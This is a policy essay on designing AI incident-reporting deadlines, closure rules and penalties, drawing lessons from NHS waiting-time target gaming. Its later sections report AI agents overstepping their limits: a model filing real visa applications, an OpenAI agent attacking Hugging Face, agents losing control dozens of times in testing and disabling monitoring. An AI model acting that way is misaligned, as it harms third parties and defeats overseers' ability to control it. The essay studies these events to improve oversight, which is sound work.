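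Official figures do not show conclusively how much validation shortened the list. BBC's *Hospital treatments failing to meet demand, say experts* cites internal documents showing that validation removed 100,000 cases in April and May 2025, and that the list would otherwise have grown. Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* reports the government's reply that, over 12 months, hospitals had completed 55,000 more cases a month, while removals through validation had risen by only 13,500 a month. That increase in removals comes to 162,000 a year, yet ministers had earlier estimated about 250,000 additional removals during a single validation drive from April to June. Hospitals report some validated cases as completed, which may explain part of the difference.

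The most useful missing figure is the number of removed patients who later returned to the list, because patients who still need a hip replacement usually return and duplicate entries never do. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) confirmed that the published statistics do not show whether patients return after removal, and do not clearly separate patients who were treated from those removed without treatment. Without this information, nobody can tell how much of the validation was premature closure.

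### Leaving just before four hours

In emergency departments the clock stopped when the patient left, which explains the spike in departures just before four hours. Staff had treated some of these patients faster. Others went to a ward, where their care continued.

On average these patients do not seem to have fared worse, since the target reduced deaths among those who left in the final hour. But that average combines patients doctors admitted with those they sent home, so a benefit to one group could hide harm to the other. Deaths are also a crude measure of the harm from hasty discharge, because someone sent home with an undiagnosed wrist fracture, for example, will probably survive but return in pain.

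There is less evidence on unplanned returns than on deaths. A hospital could count unplanned returns within a week among patients who left between 3 hours 50 minutes and 4 hours. As in the research on deaths, it would have to adjust for how sick the patients were.

### What should stop the clock after an AI incident

A developer can cite several events as the end of an incident. Each of them, except a failure to reproduce the behaviour, can reasonably stop one clock, but all of them can be faked or reached too soon.

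| Event | Clock it can stop | False closure it invites | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sends a notice | Reporting | The notice contains almost nothing, or goes to the wrong address | Required facts, one official address and an acknowledgement |
| The developer cuts the system's access | Containment | One copy of an agent loses access while others keep running | A check of every copy and every password it held |
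| Testers cannot reproduce the behaviour | None | They try a few easy cases, or use different settings | Report the result, but keep the case open |
| Engineers find the cause | The account of the cause | They settle on the first plausible explanation | Show that removing the cause removes the behaviour |
| A fix passes its tests | Repair, provisionally | The tests repeat only the original case | Choose the tests beforehand and include variants |
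| A set period passes without a recurrence | Final closure | Nobody looks, or hardly anyone uses the system | Require a minimum amount of use and monitoring |

Failure to reproduce a fault is the most tempting of these because the developer can report it honestly. If a short series of tests doesn't reproduce the fault, the developer has learned that it is rare or depends on something the testers left out, but not that it is gone.

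A quiet period can also be misleading. The Anthropic model that filed real visa applications submitted one in May and 19 in August. If someone had noticed the first one immediately and opened a case with a 60-day quiet period, the case would have closed by 30 July, just before the other 19. The rule should therefore require a certain number of runs on similar tasks as well as a number of days, with someone checking the logs.

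Under the EU code of practice, a provider's final report is due within 60 days of the incident being "resolved", and the provider largely determines when that is. The GPT-4o incident, which predates the code, shows how much the deadline can depend on what counts as resolved. OpenAI had restored the older version by about 29 April, so a final report counted from then would have been due on 28 June. But the company was still working on longer-term improvements on 2 May, so if resolution means a lasting repair, the 60 days would not yet have begun.

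The code could fix this by defining resolution as the day a repair passes its stated tests or the developer permanently withdraws the faulty feature. Rolling back to an older version would count only if tests showed that the older version lacked the fault.

### Rules for pauses

The limits for a first notice and for containment should have no pauses. They last only hours, and an agent inside someone else's network does the same damage whether or not the developer has a good excuse. Repairs can take weeks, and some delays really are outside the developer's control. A rule could accept these reasons and no others:

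- A court or authority has ordered the developer in writing to leave the system unchanged, for example to preserve evidence.
- The developer needs records that only an outsider holds, has asked for them in writing, and can do no other useful work on the case.
- A fire, cyberattack or similar emergency has disabled the equipment needed for the repair.

Staff shortages and legal reviews are not on the list because the developer controls them. An unknown cause is not on the list either, because finding it is part of the work.

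Every pause should have an end date set when it begins, after which the clock restarts automatically. That would prevent the open-ended pauses found at NHS Highland. A reasonable maximum might be 14 days per pause and 30 days per case, though no study supports those exact numbers. The developer should not be able to add a pause retroactively, and the record should show when someone entered each pause, so an auditor can see whether pauses cluster just before deadlines.

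If a developer pauses the clock and blames an outside party for the delay, that party should get a copy of the pause notice. NHS Lothian's false entries lasted partly because patients did not know that the board had marked them as unavailable. If a developer says it is waiting for a hospital's logs, the hospital can reply that it sent them last week.

A closed list of reasons for pausing the clock will sometimes be unfair, because nobody can foresee every good reason for delay. The authority could grant exceptions on request and publish how many it grants. This is slower than letting developers decide for themselves, but they could then pause the clock whenever they were about to be late.

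Developers should report both the time counted and the total time that passed. Suppose a 30-day repair limit starts on 1 March and the developer finishes on 14 April, after 16 days of permitted pauses. The developer used 28 days and met the limit, but the fault lasted 44. A regulator that saw only the counted time would not know how long customers were affected. Regulators should also watch the share of time spent in pauses, especially after shortening a deadline, because that is when the Scottish figure rose.

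### Rules for closing a case

The developer should write down the tests for closing a case before it knows the results, ideally in its repair plan. Otherwise, it could leave out the tests the model failed. For the visa applications, the plan might require the model to attempt thousands of form-filling tasks, including some in which a practice page fails to load, without ever submitting a real form.

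Somebody whose performance review does not depend on the deadline should then sign off on the closure. This could be an internal auditor in a large company, while a small company with nobody suitable would need an outside assessor. Sign-off can become a formality, so the record should also show how often that person has refused. Before a serious case closes, the developer should tell the people affected and give them a few days to object. English waiting-list guidance includes a similar safeguard, a letter to patients who are removed and to their family doctors.

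Each closed case also needs a reason, such as "repaired", "feature withdrawn", "duplicate" or "not an incident". Otherwise a developer could reduce its number of open cases by merging twenty difficult ones into one. A merged case should keep the earliest start date of the cases it replaces.

The formula for unreported removals also works for incident registers. If a developer starts the quarter with 12 open cases, opens 20, reports closing 18 and ends with 10, then 12 + 20 − 18 − 10 = 4 cases are unaccounted for. There may be an innocent explanation, but the regulator should ask about them.

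If the behaviour returns, the case should reopen automatically with its original start date. In November 2025 an English MP asked whether the published wait would include the full year for a patient who had waited that long, gone through repeated validation, and still needed treatment. According to Andrew's compilation, she got no direct answer. An AI rule should specify this in advance. If a developer closes a case on day 28 of 30 and the fault comes back, the clock should resume at day 28. The developer will probably miss the limit, which is fair because its repair did not work.

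Developers will have a reason to call a recurrence a new incident. The rule should treat repeated behaviour as part of the same case unless the developer can show that it has a different cause. The definition of "the same behaviour" has to be broad enough to include filing a false form on a different website.

### Counting the cases that reopen

Suppose a developer has 20 repair cases due in a year and closes 18 on time. Its on-time rate is 18 ÷ 20, or 90 per cent. Within 60 days, 6 of those 18 reopen because the behaviour has returned. A measure of lasting closure leaves them out:

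lasting on-time closure = (closed on time − reopened within 60 days) ÷ all cases due

= (18 − 6) ÷ 20 = 60 per cent

A second developer closes 15 of its 20 cases on time, and one of those reopens, so its on-time rate is 75 per cent and its lasting rate is 70 per cent. The first developer looks better on the ordinary measure, but the second has repaired more faults within the limit.

Nobody can calculate the measure until 60 days after the last closure. With 20 cases it is also imprecise, because one or two recurrences can change a developer's position. A developer can game the window by noticing a recurrence on day 55 and recording it on day 61, so recurrences should be counted by the date of the behaviour, regardless of when the developer logs them.

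A 60-day window will also miss some slow faults. If an unrepaired fault recurs at random once every 60 days on average, the chance that it does not recur within 60 days is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. Over 180 days, it falls to e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. Regulators could publish the 60-day figure first and a 180-day figure later.

The rule's most serious weakness is that a developer can improve its score by not looking for recurrences. A developer that searches its logs every day will reopen more cases than one that waits for complaints, even if its repairs are better. The rule should require the same minimum search after every closure and also count recurrences reported by customers or outside researchers. If outsiders find most of a developer's recurrences, its own searches are probably too weak for its closure rate to show reliably how well its repairs work.

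## Keeping deadlines from displacing more urgent work

Triage distortion can happen even when a developer records every case honestly. Staff who are accountable for a deadline work on the cases that count towards it and can still be finished on time. Cases the deadline doesn't cover have to wait, and so do cases that are already late, if finishing them no longer improves the score.

### Bristol Eye Hospital

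In the early 2000s, English hospitals had a target for how long new patients waited to see a senior specialist. No target covered later appointments, although they made up 72 per cent of outpatient attendances in 2000–01, according to the National Audit Office's *Inpatient and outpatient waiting in the NHS* (2001). Later appointments matter most for a disease such as glaucoma, which needs regular checks because the sight loss it causes is permanent.

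Richard Harrad, clinical director of Bristol Eye Hospital, told the Commons Public Administration Committee's 2003 inquiry that the hospital had made room for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments. BBC News' *Targets blamed for blindness* (2003) reports that the hospital cancelled more than 1,000 appointments a month, and that some patients waited 20 months longer than planned. Twenty-five patients lost vision, most of whom had glaucoma or diabetes. One, an elderly deaf woman, went completely blind while the hospital repeatedly postponed her glaucoma appointment.

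Newspapers exaggerated the story. In a later debate (Hansard, 2004), the committee's chairman complained that the number of victims had grown from tens to thousands as the story spread. The figure of 25 is more reliable because it came from the hospital's clinical incident forms. Harrad told the BBC that targets were not bad in themselves, but that these had come with no extra resources.

Follow-up appointments still get less attention than first ones. Visionary's *Hidden NHS eye care delays risk avoidable sight loss for patients* says that more than 11.4 million people are waiting for follow-up care and that nobody has to publish how long they wait. The article covers a report by an eye-care company, which has a commercial interest in the subject. An official investigation by HSSIB, which examines patient safety in England, describes a 34-year-old woman with glaucoma who lost her sight after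 similar delays.

AI law has a comparable gap. California, New York and Illinois set a deadline for the first report of an incident, but none for checking months later that the repair still works.

### What consultants reported

The National Audit Office also asked consultants in three surgical specialties whether waiting-list targets had affected the order in which they treated patients. Of the 558 who replied, 52 per cent said the targets had made them treat some patients out of clinical order in 1999–2000, and 20 per cent said this happened frequently. They usually did so because a routine patient was approaching the 18-month maximum wait. One non-urgent sinus patient displaced urgent cases three times. Elsewhere, vasectomy reversals took priority over surgery for bladder tumours. Among the consultants who had changed the order, 80 per cent said the delay had harmed patients' condition.

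Targets also moved effort between departments. Bevan and Hood cite British Medical Association surveys in which doctors reported that hospitals had cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring emergency waits.

Treating a less urgent patient first is sometimes sensible. A short gap in an operating schedule may have room only for a minor procedure. The National Audit Office also points out that if surgeons always took the most urgent case first, some routine patients would never have their operations. A maximum wait exists partly to protect those patients.

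### Evidence that urgent patients kept their place

The survey recorded doctors' opinions of a policy that many of them disliked. *Sustaining Reductions in Waiting Times* (Appleby, Boyle and colleagues, 2005) used hospital records instead. It compared all 428,457 orthopaedic admissions from English waiting lists in 2001–02, when the maximum wait was 15 months, with admissions in 1997–98, before that limit existed.

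After the limit came in, hospitals admitted about 9,300 more patients than expected who had waited around 15 months, equal to 2.2 per cent of the year's admissions. Admissions of people who had waited only one to four weeks did not fall as the deadline at the end of March approached, which suggests that the extra patients were not displacing urgent ones. The Christmas holidays disrupted these short-wait admissions far more than the deadline did. Many of the extra admissions were also for serious procedures such as hip and knee replacements. The researchers concluded that serious, widespread distortion was unlikely, and that any patients hospitals did push back were probably among the less urgent.

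This is good evidence against a national problem in orthopaedics, but it could miss a serious problem at a single hospital. It also treats a short wait as a sign of urgency, which is only roughly true. And it could not have detected what happened in Bristol, because cancelled follow-up appointments don't appear in admission records.

The same researchers surveyed consultants at eight hospital trusts and got 78 replies. A third said they had treated patients out of clinical order. At trusts with consistently short waits, one of 14 consultants said so, compared with 23 of 54 at the other trusts. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because a hospital with enough capacity can treat both the urgent patient and the one whose wait is about to exceed the limit.

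### The 18-week standard

Since 2012, English hospitals have had a target that, at the end of each month, at least 92 per cent of all patients on their waiting lists for planned treatment should have been waiting less than 18 weeks since referral. In *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023) examined the monthly results of about 130 trusts from January 2016 to September 2021.

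Trusts' results spiked sharply at 92 per cent in every financial year until the pandemic, when very few trusts could reach the target and the spike disappeared. Without the target, about as many results should have fallen just below 92 per cent as just above it. Fines for missing the target ended in 2017–18, but the spike shrank only slightly afterwards. The researchers suspect that managers also wanted to keep their hospitals from looking worse than others.

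Quinn and colleagues infer, without data on individual patients, that some hospitals chose patients to help meet the target. The spike could also come from altered records, or from hospitals that eased off once they reached 92 per cent.

The standard rewards hospitals for treating patients who have already waited more than 18 weeks ahead of urgent new ones. Suppose 92 of the 100 people on a hospital's list have waited less than 18 weeks. If the hospital treats someone who has waited 30 weeks, its score rises to 92 out of 99, or 92.9 per cent. If it treats an urgent patient referred last week, its score falls to 91 out of 99, or 91.9 per cent, and it misses the target. In *Targets*, an editorial on the study, Edwards and Black add that once a patient passes 18 weeks, further waiting doesn't affect the score. A hospital therefore gains nothing by treating someone who has waited 50 weeks before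 someone who has waited 19.

Some targets produce much less bunching than others. Quinn, Bird and Lilford (2024), in *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service*, studied three limits for cancer patients from 2010 to 2023. They found statistically clear bunching in every year for the 62-day limit from referral to treatment, but in only three years each for the two-week limit on seeing a specialist and the 31-day limit on starting treatment after a decision. Most hospitals met the two shorter limits comfortably for much of the period but struggled with the 62-day one. The limits also differed in their fines, patient numbers and steps of care, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

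### More flaws than people can fix

Nobody has surveyed AI developers about whether deadlines change the order of their work. But software security has the conditions that distort triage, because AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that by mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities newly recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, by Krebs on Security, reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any previous full year.

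Many maintainers have far fewer engineers than Microsoft. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed. Some of the remaining reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger.

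Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that VulnCheck says has barely changed. The order of repairs therefore matters more than the number. A maintainer with a single deadline for 100 reports could fix 98 on time and leave open the two that attackers will use. The four questions in CISA's new rule are a reasonable way to guess which vulnerabilities those will be.

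The response to an AI incident is likely to be limited by how few engineers understand the system. The same person may be needed to cut off an agent, trace what it did and explain it in a report. If the law sets a deadline only for the report, that person has a reason to write it first.

### A queue of five cases

Suppose a team can close one case a day. It has four minor cases, due on days 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one severe case that is already overdue. Each minor case does 1 unit of harm for every day it stays open, including the day the team closes it, and the severe case does 10. The numbers in brackets show the harm each case does before the team closes it.

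| Day | Minor cases first | Severe case first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor case due on day 1 (1) | Severe case (10) |
| 2 | Minor case due on day 2 (2) | Minor case due on day 2 (2) |
| 3 | Minor case due on day 3 (3) | Minor case due on day 3 (3) |
| 4 | Minor case due on day 4 (4) | Minor case due on day 4 (4) |
| 5 | Severe case (50) | Minor case due on day 1 (5) |
| Total harm | 60 | 24 |
| Closed on time | 4 of 5 (80 per cent) | 3 of 5 (60 per cent) |

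Taking the minor cases first does two and a half times as much harm but earns a better score.

It would be wrong to conclude that a team should always start with the severe case. If the severe case needed 20 days of work instead of one, taking it first would cause 290 units of harm, and taking the minor cases first would cause 250. When a team handles one case at a time and each case does a steady amount of harm per day, the best order comes from a simple ratio:

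priority = harm per day ÷ days of work needed

A severe case that takes one day has a priority of 10. If it takes 20 days, its priority is 0.5, below that of a minor case that takes one day.

The ratio is also why containment should come before almost everything else. Cutting off an agent may take an hour and stop most of the harm. The repair may then take weeks but has a much lower priority, so the team can deal with some quick cases first.

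### A second deadline and severity weights

Regulators can't correct the score just by weighting cases by severity. In the example, the severe case would be worth 10 points and each minor case 1 point, for a total of 14. But the severe case has already missed its deadline, so neither order can earn its 10 points, and taking the minor cases first still scores higher.

Another remedy is to give the severe case a second deadline, say the end of day 2. Without weights, this only produces a tie. The two remedies have to work together:

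| How the regulator scores the team | Minor cases first | Severe case first |
|---|---|---|
| Share closed on time | 80% | 60% |
| Severity weights only | 29% | 21% |
| Second deadline only | 80% | 80% |
| Severity weights and a second deadline | 29% | 93% |

The second deadline must not erase the first miss, or it would be an extension. It should also be short, and if the developer misses it too, a senior manager should have to explain the delay to the authority. Weights increase the reward for relabelling a late severe case as minor, so they are safe only if the severity tiers are based on facts that an outsider can check.

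A regulator can also set due dates case by case. In its 2021 guidance, *Measuring follow up timeliness and risk for performance reporting improvement actions*, the Royal College of Ophthalmologists asks clinicians to decide when each follow-up patient should next be seen, based on the diagnosis and the risk of harm. The hospital's system then uses that as the patient's target date. Under such a scheme, Bristol's glaucoma patients would have had deadlines too. An AI developer could set similar dates for checking each repair, with earlier dates for faults that could do more damage. The regulator would have to approve the dates for serious cases, since a developer that sets its own can choose dates that are easy to meet.

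### A recorded right to miss a minor deadline

Even with a better score, staff may be afraid to miss any deadline. The rule could therefore let a developer miss a minor case's deadline when a more serious case needs the same people. In the example, the team would use this exception for the minor case due on day 1.

To postpone a minor case's deadline for a graver one, the developer would make a short entry before the deadline expires, naming both cases, the staff it is moving, the person who decided and the new date. An auditor could later check whether those staff really worked on the graver case. Without that check, a developer could use one severe incident to excuse every late case that month.

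The right should not cover the first notice or the containment of a serious incident. A first notice takes minutes to write, and the people it warns may be able to protect themselves. If two serious incidents happen at once, the developer should contain both, even if that means switching off more than it otherwise would.

A developer might still hesitate if it expected the authority to punish it for using the right. Edwards and Black describe a better approach from COMPSTAT, the system New York police used in the 1990s to hold local commanders to account for crime. Its first leader was more likely to fire a commander who did not understand local crime patterns than one whose figures had not improved. An AI regulator could likewise be lenient with a developer that missed a minor deadline for a good reason, and scrutinize one that met every deadline while a severe case stayed open.

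### Enough staff for the cases that arrive

No order of work would close all five cases on time, because the team has more work than it can do. A good ranking achieves little in that situation, as Wales shows. The Welsh health service grades eye patients by their risk of irreversible harm, but Senedd Research's *Losing sight* reports that half of the highest-risk group, around 80,700 patients, had waited longer than was clinically safe at the end of March 2025.

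A team that receives six cases a week and closes five will have 52 more open cases after a year, whatever its deadlines. It also needs some spare capacity, because cases arrive irregularly. If cases arrive at random and the time they take varies widely, a standard formula for a single queue gives the average number of open cases:

average open cases = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy. The average number of open cases is 4 at 80 per cent, 9 at 90 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent. Real incidents may be harder to manage than the formula predicts, because they often come in groups. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI searched old records and also found the Medicare breach.

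Incident staff can use the fifth of their time that is kept free for work that is easy to interrupt, such as writing tests. A large developer could also name engineers in advance who will leave product work when the number of open serious cases passes a set level. A regulator can check whether this is enough by comparing the number of cases that arrive each quarter with the number closed, and by looking at the age of the oldest open severe case. A developer that keeps using its right to miss minor deadlines probably needs more people.

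Companies that use AI to find software flaws add to queues that other people have to clear. If an AI company sends 50 reports to the volunteers who maintain a free software library, the volunteers cannot hire staff to handle them. The company could send the most dangerous flaws first, include a tested patch with each report, or pay for help with the repairs. Holding back minor reports would shorten the queue, but it would leave maintainers unaware of flaws that attackers with similar tools could find.

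### The regulator's own queue

An authority that receives many incident reports also has to decide which to handle first, especially if developers over-report to protect themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

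If the authority judged its staff by the share of notices they processed within a day, they would have a reason to open the short, harmless ones first. It could instead sort notices by whether the model has stopped and whether the people it affected have been warned. If the answer to either question was "no" or "unknown", the notice would go to the front. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal would have gone to the front even though the breach was almost three months old, because the agency that ran the portal did not yet know about the vulnerability in its server.

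Low-priority notices still need a deadline for someone to read them, just as routine patients need a maximum wait. Otherwise, a steady flow of urgent notices could keep an official from ever opening a report that a faulty CV-sorting system has been rejecting qualified applicants for a year.

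## Choosing the compliance measure and the penalty

A score based on the share of cases closed on time gives a team no reason to finish a case that is already late. A fine can have the same defect. If a developer owes a flat $1 million for missing a 72-hour reporting deadline, it has a strong reason to report by day 3 but no financial reason to report on day 4 instead of day 10.

### A flat fine and a daily charge

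Let *t* be the number of days between the start of the clock and the report. The two simplest penalties for missing a three-day limit are:

flat fine = 0 if *t* ≤ 3, and $1,000,000 if *t* > 3

daily charge = $100,000 × (*t* − 3) if *t* > 3, and 0 otherwise

| Report sent after | Flat fine | Daily charge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 0 |
| 4 days | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 days | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
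| 29 days | $1,000,000 | $2,600,000 |

The last row shows the time between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach and its email to Services Australia. Under the flat fine, 25 of those days would have added nothing to the penalty.

The schedules also differ in how much a developer gains from a small lie. A developer that reports after 73 hours can avoid the $1 million flat fine by entering a discovery time one hour later than the true one. Under the daily charge, the same lie saves about $4,200. The ambulance trusts that "corrected" their response times had an incentive like the one a flat fine creates, since changing a time by a few minutes turned a failure into a success. Under a daily charge, a developer that reports a month late can still save a great deal by entering a discovery date a month later than the true one.

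Neither schedule rewards a developer for reporting in five hours instead of 70. A charge from the first hour would, but it would also penalize developers that had done nothing wrong. Capping the total daily charges brings back the old problem, because further delay adds nothing to the penalty once the total reaches the cap. With a cap of $1 million, that happens on day 13.

### Two results from incentive theory

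Economists have a general argument for penalties that grow steadily. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employer who sees only a worker's total output at the end of a period, while the worker sees the running total throughout and can change pace. If the employer pays a bonus for passing a threshold, a worker who is far ahead can slow down, one who is hopelessly behind can give up, and only those near the threshold try hard. If every extra unit earns the same pay, the worker has the same incentive every day. Under the paper's assumptions, no other pay scheme serves the employer better.

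Those assumptions are strict: luck must consist of many small, independent events that the worker can't influence, and the worker's dislike of risk must not change with wealth. They fit a hospital's year reasonably well because it treats thousands of patients, but the outcome of a single AI incident may depend on whether one engineer notices one log entry. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a daily charge is best for incident reports. Its reasoning about coasting and giving up still applies, because a developer always knows how late its report is.

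Holmström and Milgrom's second result is a reason not to make any charge too large. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) deals with a worker with several tasks, some hard to measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a strong reward for a measurable one draws effort away from the rest. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher paid by test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. When tasks compete this way, the best incentive for the measured task is weaker than it would be if that were the only task, and sometimes a fixed salary is best.

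This result assumes that people do a fair amount of useful work without a reward. For AI reports, the measurable task is filing on time and the unmeasured one is finding out what happened. A heavy fine for lateness alone will produce punctual reports with little in them. But with no fine, the law would depend on developers being willing to report. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents voluntarily, but other companies might not.

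### Job-training centres that chose when to count

The best-known evidence on thresholds and timing comes from an American job-training programme. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, local agencies trained poor and unemployed people and could earn extra money by meeting performance standards. One standard was based on the share of trainees who had a job on the day the agency formally closed their files.

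Agencies had some choice about that day because they could close a file up to 90 days after the training ended. They did best to close the file of a trainee with a job immediately and keep an unemployed trainee's file open in case the trainee found work. At the end of the year, an agency safely above its standard could close the files of its remaining unemployed trainees without losing its award, whereas an agency near its standard did better to carry them into the next year.

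In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that training agencies timed their reporting to increase their awards. They also found that this gaming made the training less effective, which suggests that it used up staff time and was not just harmless bookkeeping.

An annual score for AI developers would create the same opportunity. If a developer had to report 90 per cent of its incidents on time and had already missed that target for the year, it could file all its overdue reports before 31 December at no further penalty and start January with none outstanding. A charge for each late report removes that option, because every late report adds to the penalty however many the developer has already filed that year.

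### How England revised the four-hour measure

In the early years of the four-hour target, hospitals had to meet the limit for 98 per cent of patients, with the other 2 per cent reserved for people who clinically needed to stay longer. Andrew Lansley, who became health secretary in 2010, proposed abolishing the target but settled for lowering the share to 95 per cent and giving the target less importance.

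Hospitals had met the target for more than half a decade by then. Performance fell from 2011 onwards, and in December 2021 major emergency departments dealt with only about 60 per cent of patients within four hours. The lower percentage can't explain a fall of that size on its own, since wards were also short of beds and the pandemic had disrupted care. Still, hospitals could not comfortably meet the lower standard.

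In 2019 NHS England proposed replacing the target. Its medical director, Stephen Powis, suggested measuring the average time patients spent in the department, the time to a first assessment, and how quickly patients with critical conditions such as stroke got treatment. Fourteen hospital trusts began testing these measures that May and stopped publishing their four-hour results. The pandemic interrupted the trial. A longer list of measures followed in December 2020. In 2022 another health secretary, Sajid Javid, called four hours "the wrong target".

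The government kept it anyway. A recovery plan in January 2023 set hospitals a target of 76 per cent by March 2024, and the trial trusts went back to reporting four-hour results later in 2023. In 2026 the official standard is still 95 per cent, but the working goals are 78 per cent by March 2026 and 82 per cent by March 2027.

An average has the advantage that every minute counts, including the minutes after a patient has passed four hours. But many short stays can hide a few very long ones. If 90 patients stay two hours and ten stay 20 hours, the average is 3.8 hours, which seems acceptable. NHS England's later list of measures sensibly included a count of stays over 12 hours to catch such cases. This made the list longer, and it is harder for the public to hold a hospital to ten numbers than to one.

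### Scoring a handful of incidents

Percentages work for hospitals because luck largely cancels out across many patients. If a department sees 3,000 patients and each has a 95 per cent chance of leaving within the limit, luck will usually move its score by less than one percentage point.

A developer with three serious incidents a year can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent for on-time reporting. If it has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each deadline, it will report all three incidents on time with a probability of 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. A developer with a 70 per cent chance of meeting each deadline will still have a perfect year about 34 per cent of the time. A perfect score or a single late report is therefore only weak evidence of how reliable a developer is.

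The elapsed time for each case says more. Here are two invented developers with a 72-hour limit:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to report each incident | 70, 71, 71 | 5, 8, 90 |
| Reported on time | 100% | 67% |
| Average | 71 hours | 34 hours |
| Longest | 71 hours | 90 hours |

A looks better on the percentage, but the people affected by two of B's incidents got their warnings almost three days sooner than anyone affected by A's. Under the daily charge, B would pay $75,000 for its 18 late hours and A would pay nothing, which is tolerable as long as the regulator also publishes the times. The regulator should list the longest delay separately because a good average can hide it, as in the emergency department.

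With so few cases, the regulator can also read each file. A reviewer could ask why B's third report took 90 hours, whether anyone could have used it sooner, and why A always needed nearly the full three days. But reviewers will sometimes disagree, and a company with good lawyers may argue its way out of a deserved penalty. It therefore makes sense to base the initial penalty on how long the report took, then use the review to decide whether to reduce the penalty, increase it or demand changes in how the company works.

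### The fines in AI law

The American laws set maximum fines and leave the amount to the courts. As Gluck summarises them, California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states the amount depends on the violation's severity, so a court could fine a 30-day delay more heavily than a one-day delay. Neither law specifies how much more, so a developer on day 4 cannot work out what another week would cost.

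New York does charge large developers $1,000 a day, but for failing to file a required statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, or for filing a false one. California's law requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but the Attorney General can seek fines only from large ones, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

For a company of that size, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The company could easily gain more than that by keeping quiet for a month before a funding round or a big contract.

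The EU's maximum is much higher. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission must consider how long the breach lasted. This makes the fine closer to a charge that grows with delay, though again without a fixed rate.

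The penalties for high-risk systems are less clear. Article 99, as adopted in 2024, sets a similar ceiling of €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of listed duties, but the list does not include Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents. Member states have to set the penalties for breaches not on the list, so the fine for a late report about a CV-sorting system may depend on the country.

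### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has not fined OpenAI under SB 53 for the Hugging Face attack because state officials said the law did not require a report. Attorney General Rob Bonta instead sued the company under older laws on 16 November 2026. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) explains that the main claim relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. Bonta also calls the company a public nuisance.

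*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the allegation that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would cost $200,000. If a court instead counted each of the 17,000 automated actions that Hugging Face recorded, the total would be $42.5 million. That range is too wide to help anyone decide how quickly to report.

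A lawsuit of this kind can address conduct that a reporting rule misses, such as running a dangerous test in a weak sandbox, and the threat of being sued may make developers more careful. But this lawsuit was filed almost four months after the attack became public and may take years to finish, so it is a poor substitute for a penalty for late reporting.

It may also make them more guarded. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings. But the complaint also criticises OpenAI for secrecy. Smalley quotes its claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent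 one and notified the organisations affected.

### When severity works

England's "targets and terror" regime is the strongest evidence that harsh consequences get results. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* summarises Gwyn Bevan's research on the regime. In Wales, by contrast, people thought failure brought extra money, and by 2002 hospital waits had risen there while falling in England. Scotland later began holding its health service to account more firmly, and then caught up with England.

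Bevan concludes that sanctions work when a target accurately measures something important and is hard to manipulate. When the target is only a proxy for what matters, as in policing, sanctions can make performance worse. LSE lists ambulance response times among the hard-to-manipulate measures, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that a third of English ambulance trusts had altered theirs.

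Because developers often hold the only evidence of an AI incident, a harsh penalty may lead them to hide the incident instead of reporting it faster. Harsh penalties work best for containment, because the owner of an attacked server can often see whether the attack has stopped. They are most dangerous for near misses inside a company's own network, because nobody else would discover them.

### A lower charge for coming forward

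A daily charge can make hiding an incident more attractive the longer the charge runs. If the charge were $100,000 a day and the three-day limit ran from the incident itself, a developer that found an overlooked incident 40 days after it happened would owe $3.7 million if it reported the incident that day, and nothing if it deleted the file and nobody noticed.

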